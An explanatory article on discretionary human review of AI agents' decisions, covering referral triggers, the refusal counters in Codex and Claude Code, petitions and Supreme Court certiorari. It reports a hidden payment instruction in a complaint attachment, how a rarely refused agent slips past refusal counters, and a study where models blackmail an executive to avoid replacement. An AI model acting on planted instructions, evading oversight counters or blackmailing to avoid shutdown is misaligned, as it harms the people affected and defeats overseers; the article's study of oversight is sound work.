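# Discretionary human review of decisions made by AI agents

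## What discretionary review is and how it differs from an appeal

In discretionary human review, a person or panel may re-examine an AI agent's decision but may also decline to. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and acts on the world, for example by running commands, moving money or suspending accounts. If the reviewers decline a case, the agent's decision stands without a ruling on whether it was right. The term comes from the law of appeals, where many supreme courts choose which cases they will hear. In an appeal of right, by contrast, reviewers must take the case once an entitled person asks, and they must rule on the merits, that is, on whether the original decision was correct.

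Discretionary review attracts interest because organisations now hand agents more decisions than their staff could read. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats continuous human oversight of every agent workflow as impractical at scale but still holds humans accountable for the results. Discretionary review, in which a human authority steps in rarely and chooses where, is one way to try to maintain that accountability without continuous oversight.

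### What it means for an agent to decide

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but IMDA says that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to proceed. For example, an agent that can only warn, suspend or clear a seller has a small action-space but may have complete autonomy within it.

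Saying that an AI agent "decides" implies nothing about whether it has a mind. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. Their example is a grievance office in a state revenue department, where a chain of agents reads citizens' complaints and can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. One complaint arrives with a scanned attachment containing an instruction to pay the refund and close the file, in text that the model can read but a person cannot see. The language model produces the words "process the refund", which are the output and have no effect by themselves. A planning component adopts those words as its next step, which is the decision. The action occurs when a software tool runs with credentials that can move money, without any person having chosen to pay.

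An agent makes a decision when its software, rather than a person, chooses among the available options. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish agents from assistants, which help with decisions that a human then carries out. An agent replaces the human within a set scope, leaving people to design that scope and handle the exceptions.

### Acting for someone and deciding about someone

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the programmer gives the permission, sees the changed files, suffers most of the damage from a bad edit and can usually undo it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that operate inside a user's own accounts, calls the agent's authority in such cases derivative, meaning that the agent acts for the account holder and within the limits they have set.

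An online marketplace's agent that suspends a seller also has derivative authority, but that authority comes from the marketplace. The seller did not appoint the agent, may never see the record of what it did, and cannot reverse the suspension. A claimant whose insurer's agent refuses a claim is in the same position.

The same agent can be in both situations within an hour, so it is safer to sort decisions than agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of a repository change that alters a colleague's work and a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

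The distinction matters for review because the person with information about a possible error may lack the power to act on it. Shavell (2009), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, argues that appeals exist because losing parties tend to have some idea of whether the court erred, and a right to start an appeal puts that information to use. The programmer can act on such information directly, while the suspended seller has to rely on someone else to act.

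Good controls for the first situation may do very little for the second. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agent systems, looking for features that would let someone answer for an agent's actions. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, but a way for a user or affected person to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. The sample was purposive and limited to public documents, so it can't show how many organisations have such a process but don't publish it. It does suggest that designers have thought much less about the people affected by an agent's actions than about the people using the agent.

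### Before, during and after the action

Suppose a seller of refurbished phones uploads her supplier's invoices, and the marketplace's AI agent mistakes them for forgeries. A human could become involved at three different points.

Under approval of each decision, the agent prepares the suspension and waits for a moderator to answer an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one proposed action before the agent takes it. The phone seller keeps trading until the moderator answers. Under monitoring with power to intervene, the agent suspends her without waiting, while someone watches a feed of its actions and can halt the agent or undo what it has done. Under review after the fact, a reviewer looks at the suspension only after her shop has closed. The reviewer can reopen it but can't bring back customers who bought elsewhere while it was closed.

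Real systems mix these. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, in which a human approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only at critical steps or failures, or only observes and may audit the actions later. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, instead bases oversight on each action's risk and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without human involvement, medium-risk ones go ahead with notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones need explicit approval.

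Approval is the only one of the three that can prevent the harm altogether, but it is limited by human attention. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats setting the number of prompts as an unsolved problem, because people approve mechanically when there are too many, and with too few, the prompt comes after an irreversible step.

Discretionary review also differs from an approval prompt in what happens when the human does nothing. If the moderator doesn't answer an approval prompt, the agent stalls and the marketplace loses time, so AWS recommends time limits after which the request passes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. If the reviewing panel doesn't take up a case, the suspension continues and the seller loses her shop.

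### Escalation and the superior channel

Escalation means passing a decision from the agent, or from a routine reviewer, to someone with more authority. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as interrupting the agent, sending the decision to a higher authority, and resuming only when that authority responds. The authority may be a human, a more-authorized agent or an external workflow. The broader sense also covers cases that move upwards after the agent has acted, as the phone seller's would.

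The top level of review is the superior channel, the person or panel with authority to overrule both the agent and the routine reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict if no one can name the decision's owner, and that an owner who cannot stop, revise or narrow the action needs that power before anyone assigns them blame. A support desk that can apologise to the phone seller but cannot reopen her shop is not a superior channel, even if its staff are senior.

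Cases reach the superior channel in three ways. A referral is an escalation by the agent or the software around it, for instance when a suspension would affect an unusually large seller. A petition is a request for review from a person affected by the decision, here the phone seller. A call-up is a review that the superior channel opens on its own initiative, perhaps after a newspaper reports a wave of suspensions among phone dealers.

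Referral requires nothing from the seller and no monitoring by the panel, but a small experiment shows why it may not be enough on its own. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent that investigates suspected fraud on 60 cases, and the agent decided 39 of them correctly. A rule for passing cases to a human, based partly on disagreement between the agent and a separate classifier, picked out two cases. Both were agent errors, but the rule missed the other 19. The researchers had devised the rule after seeing where the agent failed, which if anything should have improved its results, and 60 cases are too few to show how such rules perform in general. Still, software that fails to detect an error will often fail to refer it, while the phone seller may recognize the error within minutes.

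### What changes when the reviewer may refuse

If the phone seller has an appeal of right, the panel must examine her invoices and either uphold the suspension or lift it. Under discretionary review, the panel may instead decline her petition without considering the merits.

The best-known model of discretionary review is the U.S. Supreme Court. Under Rule 10 of the *Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), review is a matter of "judicial discretion" rather than right, and the Court grants it only for compelling reasons. A denial of review leaves the lower court's judgment standing and implies no opinion about it. When the Court refused a petition from Maryland in 1950, Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for himself, explained that a denial means only that fewer than four justices thought the Court should take the case.

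When a panel declines to review a decision, it has not ruled that the decision was correct. People easily forget this, and a marketplace would have a motive to forget it. Suppose 5,000 suspended sellers petition and the panel takes 200 cases. It may have declined any of the other 4,800 because it thought the agent was right, because it thought the case was unimportant, or because it ran out of time that month. A company that reported those 4,800 suspensions as "upheld" would have no evidence for that claim.

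Shavell offers an economic reason for designing a system this way. In his model, discretionary review is a cheap preliminary look that either ends the case or sends it on to a full hearing. In his example, the look costs $20,000, a full appeal costs $100,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The look shows whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%.

If a case has an even chance of reversal, a direct appeal has an expected benefit of $125,000 and costs $100,000, for a net gain of $25,000. If a preliminary look comes first, half of such cases prove weak and end there. The other half proceed, each with an expected net value of 0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000 = $125,000. Half of that, less the $20,000 cost of the look, is $42,500, which is more than the net gain from a direct appeal. If the chance of reversal is 80%, a direct appeal yields $100,000, while looking first yields only about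 $89,000 because seven in eight cases go on to a full hearing anyway. For cases with a very low chance of reversal, neither option is worth the money.

A randomly chosen suspension by a fairly accurate agent would fall in that last group. On this reasoning, the panel should leave it alone unless someone, most likely the seller, has grounds to think it unusual. However, the model assumes that a review has no value if it confirms the original decision, whereas a marketplace that does not know how often its agent errs can learn from confirmations too.

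The comparison with a supreme court also has limits. Shavell reports that litigants in common-law countries typically have a right of appeal at the first level and face discretionary review only at higher levels. By the time a supreme court declines a case, other judges have usually considered it twice, whereas the phone seller may have had no human consider hers at all. Her complaint is that the agent misread some invoices, and under Rule 10 the Court rarely grants review for erroneous factual findings or the misapplication of a properly stated rule. A panel that faithfully applied the Court's criteria would therefore probably turn her down.

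Shavell explains why such criteria exist. Some benefits of review, such as settling conflicts between lower courts, go to society and not to the litigant. A panel seeking those benefits wants a case that will clarify a rule for thousands of sellers, while the phone seller wants her shop back. Sometimes one case can do both, but this isn't guaranteed.

### The marketplace in numbers

Suppose the marketplace's agent suspends 100,000 accounts a month, and 2,000 of those suspensions are wrong. A senior panel can overrule any suspension. It has time to review 200 cases fully, which means reading the record and the seller's evidence and reaching its own conclusion. These numbers are invented to make it easier to compare different ways of using the panel.

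Nobody in this example knows that 2,000 sellers were wrongly suspended. The marketplace can count suspensions and complaints, but it cannot work out the number of errors from either count, because some wrongly suspended sellers open a shop elsewhere instead of complaining, and some rightly suspended sellers complain. Anyone who did know the number would see that the panel cannot rescue everyone, because even if all 200 of its cases were mistakes, 1,800 wrongly suspended sellers would remain.

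The panel could use its 200 reviews to correct individual mistakes, to find out how often the agent errs, or to make a ruling that changes how the agent treats supplier invoices next month. Time spent on one of these may leave less for the others, and they benefit different parties: this month's petitioners, next month's sellers, the buyers whom suspensions protect from fraud, or the marketplace.

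## How a case reaches the human authority

The marketplace's panel does not have time to look through every suspension, so it depends on other people and on software to bring it cases. Referrals, petitions and call-ups tend to bring different cases, so a mistake missed by one route may still reach the panel through another.

### Referral in two coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed referral procedures for their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. In both procedures, a second AI system checks the agent's actions before a case goes to the agent's user, who is the human authority.

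Codex, from the AI company OpenAI, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It must request approval to go beyond those limits, for example to run a command with extra permissions, edit a file outside the permitted folders or open a new website. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a setting that sends these requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. Anything the sandbox already permits goes ahead without review.

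The reviewer agent reads a shortened transcript and the exact action proposed, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex returns the reviewer's reasons to the main agent, with an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The main agent must then find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user. It asks only if it gives up looking for an alternative, and the user may not have heard of the matter before then.

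A counter gives the user another chance to find out. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten refusals within the last 50 reviews of the same turn (the work that follows one message from the user). Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive refusals, so an agent whose requests were alternately refused and approved would never reach three in a row, but it would reach ten refusals at its nineteenth request. An agent refused only on every sixth request could carry on indefinitely without the counter alerting anyone, because no stretch of 50 reviews would contain more than nine refusals.

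The user can also overrule some refusals. Codex lists up to ten recent refusals, and the user can approve one for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer agent then reviews the retry, taking the user's approval into account, but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In those cases, the human authority is whoever sets the policy, who in a company may be an administrator whose settings take precedence over the user's.

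Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, has a similar arrangement called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the human. If the agent is running without a user interface, Claude Code ends the process instead, because there is nobody to ask.

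The limit of 20 blocks covers the whole session, so an agent blocked at every sixth check would have its case sent to the user at the 120th. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. At that rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit after about 5,000 checks, or be stopped sooner if it was mistakenly blocked three times in a row.

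Both systems have since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) kept the limits of three and 20 and specified that Claude Code returns to manual approval when the agent reaches either. Auto mode became the default on several paid plans, and an update of 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps. The post also describes "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. According to a footnote, OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review, so the exact numbers for Codex may also have changed.

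Both counters track only refusals, so they miss any dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its user's authorisation, and the classifier allowed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something in the session for the user's consent. Anthropic still considers auto mode safer than ordinary permission prompts, because users approved 97% of those prompts in its August figures and paid testers in its study missed most dangerous commands.

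These procedures refer a case to the person the agent is acting for. Neither has a step for notifying anyone else, such as a colleague whose work a command would delete. The marketplace could adopt the procedures, but it would have to send the referrals to its panel and decide what should trigger them.

### What sets off a referral

A referral rule can depend on several features of a decision. The examples below show how the marketplace might use each feature, and which wrong suspensions would still not be referred.

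| Trigger | Example rule | Mistakes that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Refer every permanent closure | Errors in ordinary, temporary suspensions |
| Stakes | Refer any seller with monthly sales above $50,000 | Errors about small sellers |
| Uncertainty | Refer any case in which the agent's confidence is below 80% | Errors that the agent makes confidently |
| Repeated refusal | Refer after a checking system blocks the agent three times in a row | Errors that the checking system shares |
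| Novelty | Refer invoices in a format new to the agent | Errors about familiar documents |

Designers usually combine several escalation triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. With a threshold of 80% and a limit of $500, an agent that is 95% sure about a $600 refund must still refer it because of the amount.

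In that rule, the agent is uncertain whether the action will succeed. *Think Before You Act* (2026) instead has the agent escalate when it is uncertain whether the rules permit the action, when a rule prohibits it, or when the action is irreversible. For example, an agent may be certain that it can close an account but unsure whether it is allowed to. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, has the agent give a reason when it abstains, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. The reason would help the marketplace route the case. Conflicting policies may need a ruling from the panel, while insufficient evidence may only require a routine reviewer to ask the seller for another document.

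Novelty is harder to put into a rule, because someone has to define what counts as normal. Codex's check on new websites is a simple example. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious system that continuously compares an agent's behaviour with its expected pattern and narrows what the agent may do when the two diverge, even if the agent hasn't broken a rule. They have not yet tested the design.

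A trigger that sounds selective can still refer more cases than the panel can review. If irreversible decisions must be referred, a strict reading would cover all 100,000 suspensions, because any suspended shop may lose customers for good. Even a rule that referred only 1% of suspensions would produce 1,000 cases for a panel with time for 200. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues more generally that a percentage defines an operating policy only if it comes with the expected number of human cases.

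### Why a confidence threshold fails on its own

Evidence from a medical system suggests that if agents refer only the cases they are unsure about, some of the most serious cases will not reach people. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents arranged in three tiers, with roles such as nurse, pharmacist and specialist. Each agent rates the risk of a case, gives a confidence score from 0 to 1 for that rating and indicates whether the case should go up a tier. The higher tier can reject the escalation. The second tier accepted 85% of escalations from the first, and the third accepted 70% of those from the second. The system then determines whether to request human oversight.

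The final agent's median confidence was higher when the system requested a human than when it did not. Scores above about 0.90 were mostly in cases that the system had rated as high or critical risk. Kim and colleagues conclude that the system was responding to the stakes and not simply to its own doubts. The score measures confidence in the risk rating, so an agent with a high score may be very sure that a patient is in danger, which is a good reason to call a doctor. A rule that referred only low-confidence cases would not refer that patient.

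This result calls for caution because the cases came from benchmarks, the models scored their own confidence, and the analysis did not establish that the system referred the cases that most needed a human. In a separate test with 20 triage scenarios, doctors' feedback raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 12 without making any correct answer wrong, although the six doctors averaged only about 52% on their own. That test was small and doesn't show whether the system asked for feedback when it was needed.

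A confidence threshold also ignores the size of the possible loss. Suppose the agent is 90% sure it should suspend a hobbyist, who would lose $100 in sales if the agent were wrong, and 99% sure it should suspend a business, which would lose $100,000. With a 95% threshold, the agent would refer the hobbyist's case to a human but suspend the business on its own, even though the expected loss from error is $10 for the hobbyist and $1,000 for the business.

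Even if the marketplace adjusted for stakes, it would miss errors the agent makes confidently, because they leave little doubt for software to measure. If the agent has learned that a certain kind of invoice is usually forged, it may be 98% sure that the phone seller's genuine invoices are fake. The referral rule in the fraud-detection experiment missed most of the agent's errors even though it also drew on a second model.

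Making agents quicker to ask does not fully solve the problem either, because they can also ask too much. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks with known blockers, gaps that a simulated human can help resolve. It measures precision, the share of the agent's questions that are relevant to a blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve. It combines them into one score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

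On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks one good question and resolves one blocker has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for a score of 0.40. An agent that asks 20 questions, of which four are relevant and resolve all four blockers, has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.33. Both agents therefore get similarly low scores on the benchmark. The marketplace might reasonably prefer the second, since a pointless referral takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a missed one can cause a seller to lose her shop.

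How often an agent should ask also depends on how busy the humans are. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks some information can search for it again or ask the person, and each successful search leaves the person free for another agent. Once an agent has finished everything it can do without the information, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine whether it should search again or ask. Having more independent work can make it better to ask sooner, presumably because the agent has something to do while it waits. The paper also mentions that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short. That makes sense for managing a queue, but two sellers with identical cases could get different treatment because the agent suspended one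 of them in a busy week.

### Why the agent must not control the only route

An agent has no reason to refer a mistake it doesn't recognise. If an attacker is influencing the agent, it also has a reason not to refer the case. For example, whoever hid the payment instruction in the complaint to the revenue office would have wanted the agent to follow it without consulting a supervisor.

Kim and colleagues tested a version of this problem by adding agents told to prefer low-risk ratings, justify doing too little and resist escalating cases. The system's safety scores fell as the share of these agents rose, although they stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems. Having several agents able to raise a case helped, but the system still depended on agents being willing to do so.

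The alternative is to put some triggers in software that the agent cannot alter. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a component outside the agent that pauses its work when certain conditions arise, however confident the agent is. In one example, an agent tries to bring forward a chemotherapy cycle. The agent has permission to change the treatment schedule, but the policy requires an oncologist's approval for this step, so the component stops all schedule changes until the oncologist decides. The agent cannot opt out, and it never sees the contact details of the people who receive the request.

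Sato's proposal also includes a record of every time an external trigger fires when the agent has expressed no uncertainty. In the marketplace, this record would be a promising place for the panel to look for errors the agent made with confidence. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it has no formal standing there.

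Blycha and colleagues make the same separation in their design. A layer between the agent and the outside world checks each action against rules that a responsible person has approved, and decides when to escalate. The agent can neither suppress an escalation nor generate a false one. If there are too many escalations, the design tightens the limits on the agent or requires a second human approver. This is sensible because an agent could otherwise bury one important case under hundreds of trivial ones.

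None of this rules out giving the agent a way to ask for help. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) tested whether offering models an escalation channel would reduce harmful behaviour. The experiment reused a fictional scenario from Anthropic in which an agent with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The scenario tests whether the agent will use the affair to blackmail the executive.

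Gomez ran the scenario on ten language models, collecting 66,600 samples. Without any countermeasure, the models resorted to blackmail in about 39% of samples on average. When they had an externally controlled escalation channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1.2%. Adding compliance reminders by email lowered it to about 0.9%.

This effect is large, but it comes from one invented scenario and from models available in 2025. The experiment mainly measured whether the models committed blackmail, so it did not test whether they would refer ordinary mistakes, such as a misread invoice. Most importantly for a discretionary panel, the channel guaranteed review. A panel that can decline cases cannot make that promise, and an agent might behave differently if it expected its referral to go unread.

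### Petitions and how few people make them

The phone seller knows her supplier is real, however confident the agent is. But before she petitions, she has to learn of the decision, find out how to challenge it and decide that the attempt is worth her time. Figures from American health insurance suggest that most people don't get that far.

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses reports from insurers that sell individual plans through the federal site HealthCare.gov. In 2024 these insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, or about three in every thousand. KFF calculates that insurers upheld 66% of the denials on appeal. Its published counts give 63%, possibly because the regulator withholds counts below ten.

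Patients who lose an internal appeal can sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer. They did so at least 5,881 times, for about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. KFF could not calculate how often they won. The figures were broadly similar a year earlier, when KFF first reported that patients had appealed about 1% of denials and insurers had upheld 56% of those.

These figures cover insurers' denials whether or not an AI system was involved. They also concern appeals of right, in which the insurer has to reconsider the claim. People may use discretionary review even less often, because it doesn't guarantee them an answer.

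The people who appealed probably had better cases than average, so their success rate doesn't show that a third of all 85 million denials were mistaken. Administrative problems such as duplicate claims and missing information also made up a quarter of the stated reasons for denial, and some providers got paid by filing a new claim. But an insurer that counted only successful appeals would miss any errors that affected patients who didn't appeal.

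If the marketplace's sellers petitioned at the same rate as these patients, its 100,000 suspensions would produce about 310 petitions. If a third of those petitioners had been wrongly suspended, the petitions would reveal about 100 of the 2,000 wrong suspensions. Sellers would probably petition more often than the patients did, since losing a shop matters more than losing reimbursement for a small bill.

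People need to be told that they can petition before they can do it. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. The phone seller also needs more than a message that her account "violated our policies." She needs to know that the agent relied on her invoices, which ones it rejected, and where and by when she can send evidence. Without those details, she may write about her excellent customer ratings, and the panel will learn nothing about the invoices.

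A deadline lets the marketplace close files and encourages sellers to respond while the records are fresh. It also excludes some cases for reasons unrelated to their merits. If the seller has seven days and her supplier takes two weeks to confirm the invoices, she will miss the deadline even if her case is good. The marketplace could reduce this problem by letting her petition at once and send the evidence later.

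Requiring money or effort to petition is meant to discourage hopeless cases, but the decision to petition also depends on how much the petitioner stands to gain. Suppose a petition takes $50 worth of a seller's time. A seller with a 90% chance of recovering a shop worth $40 to her has an expected gain of $36, so she gives up. A seller with a 5% chance of recovering a shop worth $5,000 has an expected gain of $250, so he petitions. The panel therefore sees only the weaker case. Sellers also differ in their command of the language and their access to lawyers, which affects both their rights and the information the panel receives.

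KFF notes that AI tools can help patients and providers appeal denials. The same tools could write a seller's petition in a few minutes, which would help the seller with the $40 shop. They would help fraudsters too, and the panel would have many more fluent petitions to sort through.

### Call-ups, patrols and alarms

After some mistakes, nobody petitions for review. If the agent wrongly clears a seller of counterfeit chargers, the seller has no reason to complain and the buyers may never find out. The agent won't refer the case either if it doesn't recognise its error. Unless an external trigger brings the case to the panel, the panel will have to search for it.

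*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways in which the U.S. Congress can supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek remedies, and it intervenes when someone raises the alarm.

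They argued that Congress had good reasons to prefer alarms, and that observers who saw few patrols had wrongly concluded that Congress was neglecting oversight. When Congress patrols, it spends time on conduct that turns out to be fine, and its sample can easily miss the violations that upset voters most. With alarms, other people do much of the searching, and Congress can concentrate on the complaints that reach it.

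The marketplace's panel could start a call-up in either way. It might respond to an alarm, such as a newspaper report of a wave of suspensions, by opening a group of phone dealers' cases. Or it might patrol by reading a selection of last week's clearances although nobody has complained. The argument for alarms depends on somebody being able to detect the harm and having a reason to report it. That is a fairly reasonable assumption for suspended sellers, at least if they get proper notice, but a weak one for buyers of counterfeit chargers. The panel therefore most needs patrols where people are least likely to report harm.

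A panel that searches for cases itself can use data about the agent's work to decide where to look. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* treats the rate at which agents abstain as an operational signal, because too many abstentions may indicate missing tools or unclear policies. A sudden fall in the rate could also deserve attention, especially after a software update, since the agent may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The panel can follow such leads only if it has access to the agent's records. Without them, it would still depend on outside sources such as newspapers to find cases, even if it had the power to call up any case.

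### When no human answers

Whichever route a case takes, the human reviewer may be asleep, busy or on leave. The organisation should set a rule for this before the first request arrives. The rule can have the agent wait, apply a default or let the request expire.

Waiting is the strictest option, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* makes it part of the definition of escalation. Waiting protects the seller if the agent is asking for permission to suspend her. It also allows sabotage, because anyone who can trigger a referral can stop the work. Sato therefore requires a limit on how often an agent can start a referral.

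Sato also sets out what should happen when someone doesn't respond in time. The request goes to a list of people in order, each of whom has at least 60 seconds to respond. If one of them doesn't, the next must receive the request within 30 seconds. The organisation can also choose to suspend the work, end the session or approve the action automatically. Automatic approval has to pass a policy check and is never available for high-value actions. If nobody on the list responds, the work is suspended unless the organisation has chosen to end the session instead.

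For smaller questions, an agent can save time by setting a default answer that applies if nobody replies. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* gives the example of a customer who has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. The support agent asks a human which order the customer means, lists possible answers and says which one it will use if nobody replies in time. This works well if the default is easy to reverse. Leaving both orders in place for an hour is probably harmless, but cancelling both might not be. The protocol also lets a person who is finishing a shift pass open tasks to a colleague, who has to accept them, so that requests aren't left with someone who has stopped work.

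Waiting has the opposite effect for a petition, because the agent has already closed the phone seller's shop and it stays closed until she gets an answer. The marketplace could instead let the suspension expire if no human looks at her petition within, say, 14 days. With 310 petitions and 200 reviews, 110 sellers would get their shops back without a review. With 5,000 petitions and the same number of reviews, 4,800 would, many of them probably fraudsters, and others would quickly learn that petitioning was an easy way to reopen a shop. Automatic expiry might therefore suit only some sellers, such as established ones whose alleged offence poses little danger to buyers.

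Whatever rule it adopts, the marketplace should count petitions that nobody read separately from petitions that the panel read and declined. Otherwise, a staff shortage could appear in its records as thousands of panel decisions. OpenAI's Codex makes a comparable distinction. When its reviewer agent runs out of time, Codex records a timeout instead of a refusal and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

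## How a reviewing body chooses its cases

The marketplace's panel can review 200 cases a month, and petitions, referrals and call-ups could easily bring in more than that. The U.S. Supreme Court, the U.S. patent office and the Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, face the same problem and have published a good deal about how they handle it. They differ in who reads the requests first, what the selectors look for, how many votes a case needs and how much they tell the people they turn away.

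### Certiorari at the Supreme Court

Most cases reach the Supreme Court through a petition for certiorari, an order by which the Court takes up a case that a lower court has decided. *Still Questioning Certiorari* (Hartnett, 2025) traces this power to a fallback provision in an 1891 statute. The statute created a layer of appeal courts and made their decisions final in many cases, but certiorari let the Supreme Court step in if those courts proved careless.

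The U.S. Supreme Court's modern system for choosing its cases dates from 1925. Before William Howard Taft joined the Court as Chief Justice, he had called for "absolute and arbitrary discretion with respect to all business but constitutional business." Once on the Court, he and his colleagues drafted a bill and testified for it, and he wrote the passage supporting it in President Coolidge's annual address. The resulting law extended the Court's discretion to constitutional cases too. In 1988 Congress abolished almost all the remaining appeals of right.

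To win these powers, the justices assured Congress that they would use them carefully. Taft said the Court discussed and voted on every case, and that no constitutional question of real merit would escape review. According to Hartnett, the justices have kept only one of their many commitments, the rule of four, under which the Court takes a case if four of its nine members want to hear it.

Law clerks, the lawyers who assist the justices, now read the petitions first. Clerks from different justices' offices divide up the petitions and write one memo on each. A petition goes on a "discuss list" if its memo recommends taking the case, if the Chief Justice thinks it significant, or if any other justice adds it. The Court automatically denies the rest, about 97% of petitions, without the justices discussing them together.

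The written criteria barely limit which cases the justices can take. Rule 10 gives examples of good reasons to take a case, such as a conflict between lower courts or an important question of federal law that the Court hasn't settled, but the justices aren't bound by them. The Court gives no reasons when it grants or denies a petition, and it keeps the votes confidential.

U.S. Supreme Court justices sometimes explain why they voted against hearing a case, although the Court usually gives no reasons. In 2024 Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that she had voted against hearing *McCrory v. Alabama* because the lower courts had not yet considered its constitutional question enough. Future litigants can learn from such an explanation that the question is still open and that a later case might succeed.

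The Court chooses which questions to decide as well as which cases to hear. It considers only the question on which it granted review and closely related matters, so it can uphold a judgment that is wrong because of a simpler error it didn't consider. The marketplace's panel might take the phone seller's case to decide whether scanned invoices count as evidence, rule that they don't, and never notice that the agent had confused her supplier with another company. To do justice to her, the panel has to review her whole case, even if only one question in it matters to anyone else.

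The Supreme Court has also nearly stopped accepting referrals. A federal appeals court may certify a question, which means asking the Court for instructions on a point of law, but the Court last accepted one in 1981. In 2024 one appeals court declined to certify a question, remarking that an acceptance would be only the fifth in 78 years. Some judges who want the Court's attention now write dissents that read like petitions. The marketplace's routine reviewers would probably also stop referring cases to a panel that never took them, and might find less orderly ways to get its attention.

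### The Director's two powers at the patent office

A company that thinks the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) should never have granted a patent can challenge it before the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, usually through a procedure called inter partes review. One official, the USPTO's politically appointed Director, decides whether the Board may open the challenge and can also review the Board's decision.

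Director Review, the power to revise the Board's decisions, is recent. *The Not-So-Standard Model* (Eisenberg and Mendelson, 2023) recounts that a statute shielded such decisions from political review for almost 95 years, until the Supreme Court declared the statute unenforceable in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021). A party can now petition the Director for review. The Director can also open a review without a request, and needs nobody else's vote.

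In January 2026, USPTO Director John Squires vacated two decisions by the Board to review patent challenges from Yangtze Memory Technologies, according to the patent news site IPWatchdog (*USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%*, 2026). He found that the company had not rebutted evidence that it left out parties with a real interest in the challenges.

The USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) exclude the outcomes of Director Reviews from their count of decisions on opening challenges and don't list them separately. They therefore don't show how many requests for review succeed, or how often the Director reviews a decision without a request.

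The statistics do cover the Director's other power, which is to decide whether to open a challenge. If the Director refuses, the patent stays in force without a new ruling on whether the office should have granted it, much as a lower court's judgment stands when a higher court denies certiorari. Eisenberg and Mendelson note that Congress made this discretion unreviewable.

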